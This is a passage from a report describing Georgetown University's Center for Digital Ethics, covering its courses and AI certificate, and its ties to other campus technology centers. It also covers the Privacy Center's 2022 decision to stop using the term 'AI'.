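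The Center and the Georgetown Humanities Initiative run a series for a broader audience called "What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI". It has included a panel in February 2024 and a talk by Fleisher that October on why people should care about understanding AI. The public affairs network C-SPAN aired a later event on the book *Rewiring Democracy*.

In September 2026 the Center announced the video of its first Fritz Digital Ethics Forum, "Social Media, Children, and the Constitution". The forum was about how to protect children online without giving up privacy or freedom of expression, so AI was not its main subject. It brings together scholars and practitioners and is the closest thing yet to the large conference in the Center's early plans. There is still no sign of the advisory group of industry leaders or the guidelines on data sharing.

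### Teaching

Georgetown's undergraduate programs in Technology, Ethics, and Society (TES) belong to the College of Arts & Sciences, but the Center's professors do much of the work. Students can major or concentrate in Computer Science, Ethics, and Society, and a minor is open to other undergraduates. The programs started in fall 2022, and in 2026 the university put their total enrollment at 80.

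A new AI certificate could reach more people, because any student in the College can take it from fall 2026 and it requires only three courses, worth nine credits. The Hoya reported that students take one course on the science of AI, one on its applications and one on the problems it raises. Sue Lorenson, a vice dean, argued that students need all three. She said a student who learns only to use the tools is "just a power-user, not a thoughtful one". The university also had reason to think about how people use AI, because a few weeks earlier Groves, by then its interim president, had announced that it would gradually bring Google's Gemini and other AI tools into its work.

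DeNardis teaches a course for the certificate called "The Problem of AI". Georgetown University says she modeled it on "The Problem of God", which all its undergraduates take. According to the Center's *Academic Programs*, the topics include:

- who owns creative work in an age of generative AI
- who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm
- how to keep humans involved in decisions about national security, privacy and safety
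- how to find and reduce bias in systems that outsiders can't inspect
- how to prove that someone online is a live human, or that a video is real
- how to govern companion robots, AI agents and cyberattacks that no human carries out

The course reflects DeNardis's background in internet governance. Students learn that laws, technical standards, company policies and the ownership of data centers are all ways to control AI. They then have to defend their positions and make workable recommendations.

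Fleisher teaches "AI and Mind", in which students use philosophy, cognitive science and research on how AI systems work to consider what it would take for an AI system to have a mind. Kohno's course connects computer science with other disciplines, mainly through computer security.

The Center's plans for education outside ordinary courses have made less progress. Its professors mentor students in the Fritz Family Fellowship, but that program belongs to the Tech and Society Initiative. DeNardis says that TES alerts students to internships, which is much less than arranging placements in federal agencies and companies. *Academic Programs* lists no executive education and no fellowships for people from industry.

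## How does the Center fit among Georgetown's other technology centers?

By the time Georgetown announced the Center in 2021, the university already had separate centers for security policy, privacy law, public data and digital government services. All of them belong to the Tech and Society Initiative, which exists to get them working together. The Center has strong ties to the others through its people and events. Its ties through research and money are weaker, though they seem to be growing.

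### How the Initiative works

Georgetown first described the Initiative in March 2019, in *Technology for Public Good, Reducing Harm Aim of New University Network*, as a new effort to bring together research and teaching on more ethical uses of technology. It is a network rather than a department and grants no degrees, though Georgetown Tech & Society's *Programs* calls it a "sandbox" for designing degrees that other parts of the university then offer.

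Robert Groves, then provost, wrote in Georgetown University's *KGI* in 2023 that "research entrepreneurs" staff all the Initiative's units and pay for their work with outside grants and gifts. The Initiative therefore probably has little power over the units, but it can offer incentives, such as money for projects that two of them design together.

Georgetown gives two different counts of the members. The Center for Digital Ethics' *Affiliated Programs & Networks* lists "seven centers and programs", while Georgetown Tech & Society's *About* has almost the same sentence with "ten". The Center most likely copied the sentence when seven was right. In his 2023 post, Groves named seven units and announced an eighth, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI). Georgetown Tech & Society's *Contributing Programs* now also includes the computer science department and the master's program in Communication,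 Culture and Technology, which makes ten. Its entry for the Center is also outdated, since it still describes the Center as a collaboration "committed to building a new center for digital ethics".

Maggie Little was a founding co-chair of the Initiative. Emily Tavoulareas, who taught at the public policy school, was managing chair during the first two Tech and Society Weeks, in 2022 and 2023. Little was still co-chair in April 2024 and later appeared as the only chair. In June 2025, the Beeck Center's *Georgetown University Tech & Society and Federation of American Scientists Launch Fellowships* called Lynn Overmann, Beeck's executive director, the "incoming" chair.

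Georgetown Tech & Society still named Little as chair on its website in April 2026. That list was out of date, as it also had Dewey Murdick in charge of CSET seven months after he had left that post. By August 2026 Georgetown Tech & Society had corrected the list but named no chair. Overmann is probably in charge, being listed first in a small core team with managing director Katie Evans, Yoshi Kohno of the Center and four student assistants.

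The Initiative has a core team and a steering committee of twelve. Most committee members run one of the centers, and three of them, Laura DeNardis, Meg Leta Jones and Kohno, are leaders of the Center for Digital Ethics. No other center has more than two people on the committee. Jones and Kohno are listed under their teaching departments, so the Center may not formally have three votes, but it is well placed to make its views known.

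### Three neighbors

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is by far the best funded of Georgetown's other technology centers. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) reported that it began with $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker. A later grant of $42 million was enough to fund it through 2025, according to Georgetown Tech & Society's *News*, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) records another $275,000 for one year. CSET has about 50 staff, including separate analysis and data teams. Helen Toner succeeded Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and CSET has since dropped "interim" from her title.

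The $5 million behind DeNardis's chair is an endowment, so the university spends only the income. At a typical rate of four or five percent, that would be $200,000 to $250,000 a year, enough to pay a professor but not a research staff.

The Center on Privacy and Technology (the Privacy Center) is a think tank at Georgetown's law school that works on surveillance and the people it affects. Groves credited it with drawing attention to possible bias in facial recognition. The Massive Data Institute (MDI), at the McCourt School of Public Policy, uses data science on public problems. In April 2017 it opened a secure site with the US Census Bureau, the first in Washington, where approved researchers can work with restricted government data. The McCourt School announced in *McCourt School's Massive Data Institute Welcomes New Executive Director* that Amy O'Hara, a former Census Bureau executive,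 had succeeded the computer scientist Lisa Singh.

| | Center for Digital Ethics | CSET | Privacy Center | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Started** | 2022 | 2019 | Before 2019 | Before April 2017 |
| **Home** | No single school | School of Foreign Service | Georgetown Law | McCourt School of Public Policy |
| **Money** | Gifts, including endowed chairs | Large foundation grants | Outside grants and gifts | Outside grants, including $443,000 from the National Science Foundation |
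| **Method** | Research in philosophy, computer science and governance; teaching | Data analysis and policy reports | Legal and policy research; advocacy | Data science, partly with confidential government records |
| **Main audience** | Scholars, students and the public | Government decision-makers | Policymakers and communities under surveillance | Policymakers and researchers |
| **Head** | Laura DeNardis | Helen Toner | Emily Tucker | Amy O'Hara |

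If a city's police department wanted to buy facial recognition software, the Privacy Center would probably investigate whom the police planned to search for and whether any law limited them. CSET would be more interested in which countries lead in the technology and what that means for national security. MDI could help measure whether arrests changed after the purchase, and for whom. The Center for Digital Ethics would ask whether the police can use such software justly at all and who should decide, and it would need facts from the other three to answer well.

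Three more members work closer to day-to-day policy:

- **KGI** turns research on technology and information into guidance for policymakers, journalists and companies. The Knight Foundation and Georgetown committed $30 million to it in 2023, and Alissa Cooper is its first executive director.
- **The Institute for Technology Law & Policy** (the Tech Institute), at the law school, trains lawyers and congressional staff. Natalie Roisman is its executive director and Paul Ohm its faculty director.
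- **The Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation**, under Overmann, helps governments improve digital services. It has raised more than $11 million for work on safety-net benefits.

### An argument about the term "AI"

The Privacy Center and the Center for Digital Ethics disagree on what to call their subject. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) announced on 17 March 2022 that the Privacy Center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work.

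Tucker began with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a test of whether a person in conversation can tell a computer from a human. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was meaningless, but predicted that people would one day speak of thinking machines without expecting anyone to object. Tucker argued that people now do, though the machines' abilities don't justify it. People routinely write that software "judges", "decides" or "learns", and Tucker blamed technology companies for selling large amounts of computing power and data as a scientific breakthrough. Governments that want more surveillance have little reason to correct the companies.

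Tucker also drew on research by the FrameWorks Institute into how the public understands AI. The Privacy Center took two lessons from it: people don't know what AI is, and they assume it is smarter than they are. Someone who believes both is unlikely to challenge a decision made with it. The Privacy Center therefore adopted four rules for its own writing:

- Say exactly what the technology is and how it works.
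- Point out where company or government secrecy gets in the way of understanding it.
- Name the companies that make and spread it.
- Treat the people who build and use the technology as the ones who act, never the technology itself.

For example, the Privacy Center might write that states have hired ID.me, a company that uses Amazon's face-matching software, to check the identity of people who apply for unemployment benefits, instead of writing that states use AI to do this.

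The Center for Digital Ethics uses "AI" freely, including in the name of a research program and the title of DeNardis's course. Its warning that AI systems can discriminate against marginalized groups breaks Tucker's fourth rule. Tucker would want the sentence to name the employer or agency that discriminated and say whose product it used. Including those details usually makes a sentence better, because readers learn whom to hold responsible.

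The rules are less helpful with the problem Will Fleisher works on. Even the developers who built a black-box system and can inspect every part may not understand it. Tucker's second rule is about secrecy, and no disclosure law would fix this problem. Scholars also need a general word for what the products of many different companies have in common.

Part of Tucker's case is now out of date. Tucker saw no indication that computers were close to being reliably mistaken for people, but ChatGPT came out later the same year, and chatbots now often pass for human in short conversations. Tucker's argument about responsibility is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. The two centers also share many concerns, including the power of technology companies. Fleisher's course on AI and the mind covers what it means to think, a question Tucker wanted to keep open.

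The university's leaders have taken the opposite approach from the Privacy Center. *Advancing Georgetown's Human-Centered Approach to AI*, a 2026 message from three of them about giving the whole community access to Google's Gemini, lists "leadership in Technology and Society" first among their priorities. One of the three, interim provost Soyica Colbert, is also the Initiative's convener. The message mentions a Tech Institute project on AI in the legal profession and the College's new three-course AI program. It does not mention the Center, although DeNardis was on the team that launched the College's AI certificate.

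### Events and shared people

The Initiative says it builds "connective tissue" between its members. The most visible example is Tech and Society Week, which it has held every spring since 2022. In *Innovation, Policy and Ethics Topics of Inaugural Tech & Society Week*, a Georgetown University article about the first year, Murdick said institutional support and programs like the Initiative helped CSET deliver its analysis to policymakers.

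Georgetown Tech & Society listed twelve events for the week in 2025. Two or more members of the Initiative jointly hosted four of them, single members hosted five, the Initiative itself hosted two, and outside groups hosted one. The Privacy Center and Ethics Lab hosted none. The Center for Digital Ethics did better than most members, hosting two events, both jointly. One was a lecture on generative AI in systems whose failure could hurt people, given by Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems at George Mason University.

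The other was a panel on AI incidents on 17 March 2025, which the Center ran with MDI and CSET. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which using an AI system causes harm. The panel was to discuss how to define incidents, how researchers record and analyze them, and what they are missing. Jones took part for the Center, according to the Center for Digital Ethics' *Tech & Society Week March 17*.

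Incidents were a good subject for these three hosts. How an incident is defined matters a great deal, since a database of crashes and injuries will miss a person whom a bank wrongly refused a loan. Deciding which harms to count is partly an ethical question, collecting the cases is a data problem, and governments need advice on what to do about them. But there is no sign that the three centers later researched incidents together.

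In 2026 the Center's professors also took part in events hosted by other groups. The Center for Digital Ethics' *2026 Tech & Society Week* lists Fleisher at a roundtable on AI and democracy organized by two Georgetown groups outside the Initiative. DeNardis joined Singh on a panel about AI in the curriculum, and MDI was one of the hosts.

Many people belong to more than one of these units. Singh, Ohm and Murdick are affiliates of the Center. Jones is also a faculty affiliate of the Tech Institute, and Georgetown University's *Dr. Meg Leta Jones Appointed as Chair* reports that she became chair of the Communication, Culture and Technology program in July 2026. DeNardis is a professor in that program, so she and Jones each now run a unit that the other belongs to.

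The Initiative accounts for little of this sharing of staff. Georgetown designed the Center so that its professors would have their main jobs in other departments, so it would share staff with them even without a network. The planning of KGI is better evidence that these contacts produce results. DeNardis had been at Georgetown for less than a year when Groves thanked her and Ohm for helping to conceive that institute.

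### Joint research and money

Research is a better test of collaboration than events, because two centers can share a panel without changing what either of them does. The Initiative's best example is the Fritz Family Fellowship, which pays students and postdoctoral researchers to work on the social effects of technology. Professors from at least two parts of the university must design and supervise each project together. Georgetown Tech & Society's *Fritz Family Fellowship* lists 17 fellows for 2020–2021, the first year, and 38 for 2025–2026.

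Fellows have studied the surveillance of immigrants through an app called SmartLINK, ways to identify AI-generated images, and privacy within families. One fellow, Katie Wells, published a report on instant food delivery drivers in Washington that described safety risks, unpredictable wages and unpaid work. Several news organizations, including Bloomberg, covered the report. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also credited the fellowship with funding two of its research projects, on digital competition and on lawsuits about technology.

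The Center's influence on the fellowship seems to have grown recently. By October 2026 the Initiative was inviting its faculty and staff to propose new joint projects on five themes, a call the fellowship did not have in April. The themes are the Center's five research programs, with "cybersecurity ethics" renamed "cybersecurity and society". The Initiative presents them as its own, but the Center most likely supplied them, perhaps through Kohno, who is on both leadership teams. If so, the Center now helps decide what other people at Georgetown study, although the money still goes to the projects and not to the Center.

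Georgetown's technology centers were sharing grants before the Center existed. In October 2019 Little and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, won $85,991 from the public interest technology network that Georgetown had helped to found, for a project called "Embedding Ethics for Career Training in the Governance of AI". According to Georgetown University's *Philosophy Professor Partners with CSET, Receives Grant* (2019), the grant paid for trial workshops on AI and ethics in three fellowship programs for people who wanted government careers in technology. In the same round Ohm and Alexandra Givens, who then ran the Tech Institute, won $36,000 to connect computer science with law. Little's grant was part of the work of Ethics Lab and CSET, not an early project of the Center.

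Other members of the Initiative have also raised money together without the Center. In June 2025 the Beeck Center, KGI and the Tech Institute brought in four former federal officials, with support from the Knight Foundation, to work on competition, consumer protection and internet access. The Initiative brought in five more in partnership with the Federation of American Scientists. In Nextgov's *Georgetown leverages ex-fed tech experts with new fellowship program* (2025), Overmann said the chance to hire such people "just felt too good to pass up". The Center's absence is not surprising, since its professors mostly do academic research and the fellows came to work on policy.

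### The Emergent Ethics Network

The Center belongs to a second network, with the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, the Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics and the Environmental Justice Commons. An outside review praised Georgetown's past work in practical ethics and prompted a discussion about how to extend it. Groves then explained the idea for the network in Georgetown University's *A Network for Practical Ethics*. A reader who said they were at the university commented that even they had been confused about the difference between the Kennedy and Pellegrino centers.

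Groves wanted the four units to make joint appointments and share research assistants, from undergraduates to postdocs. He thought senior professors would grow closer by mentoring the same young colleague. The units later shared a communications administrator, but there is much less evidence that they made joint appointments or shared research assistants.

The Tech and Society Initiative gives the Center colleagues who know technology and policy, a yearly audience and pay for student researchers. The Emergent Ethics Network could give it ethicists, whom it needs more because it has so few philosophers. Medicine is the obvious place to start, because Groves asked what bioethicists should tell patients when machine learning systems use their medical records, and Fleisher has already worked on making disease prediction fairer.
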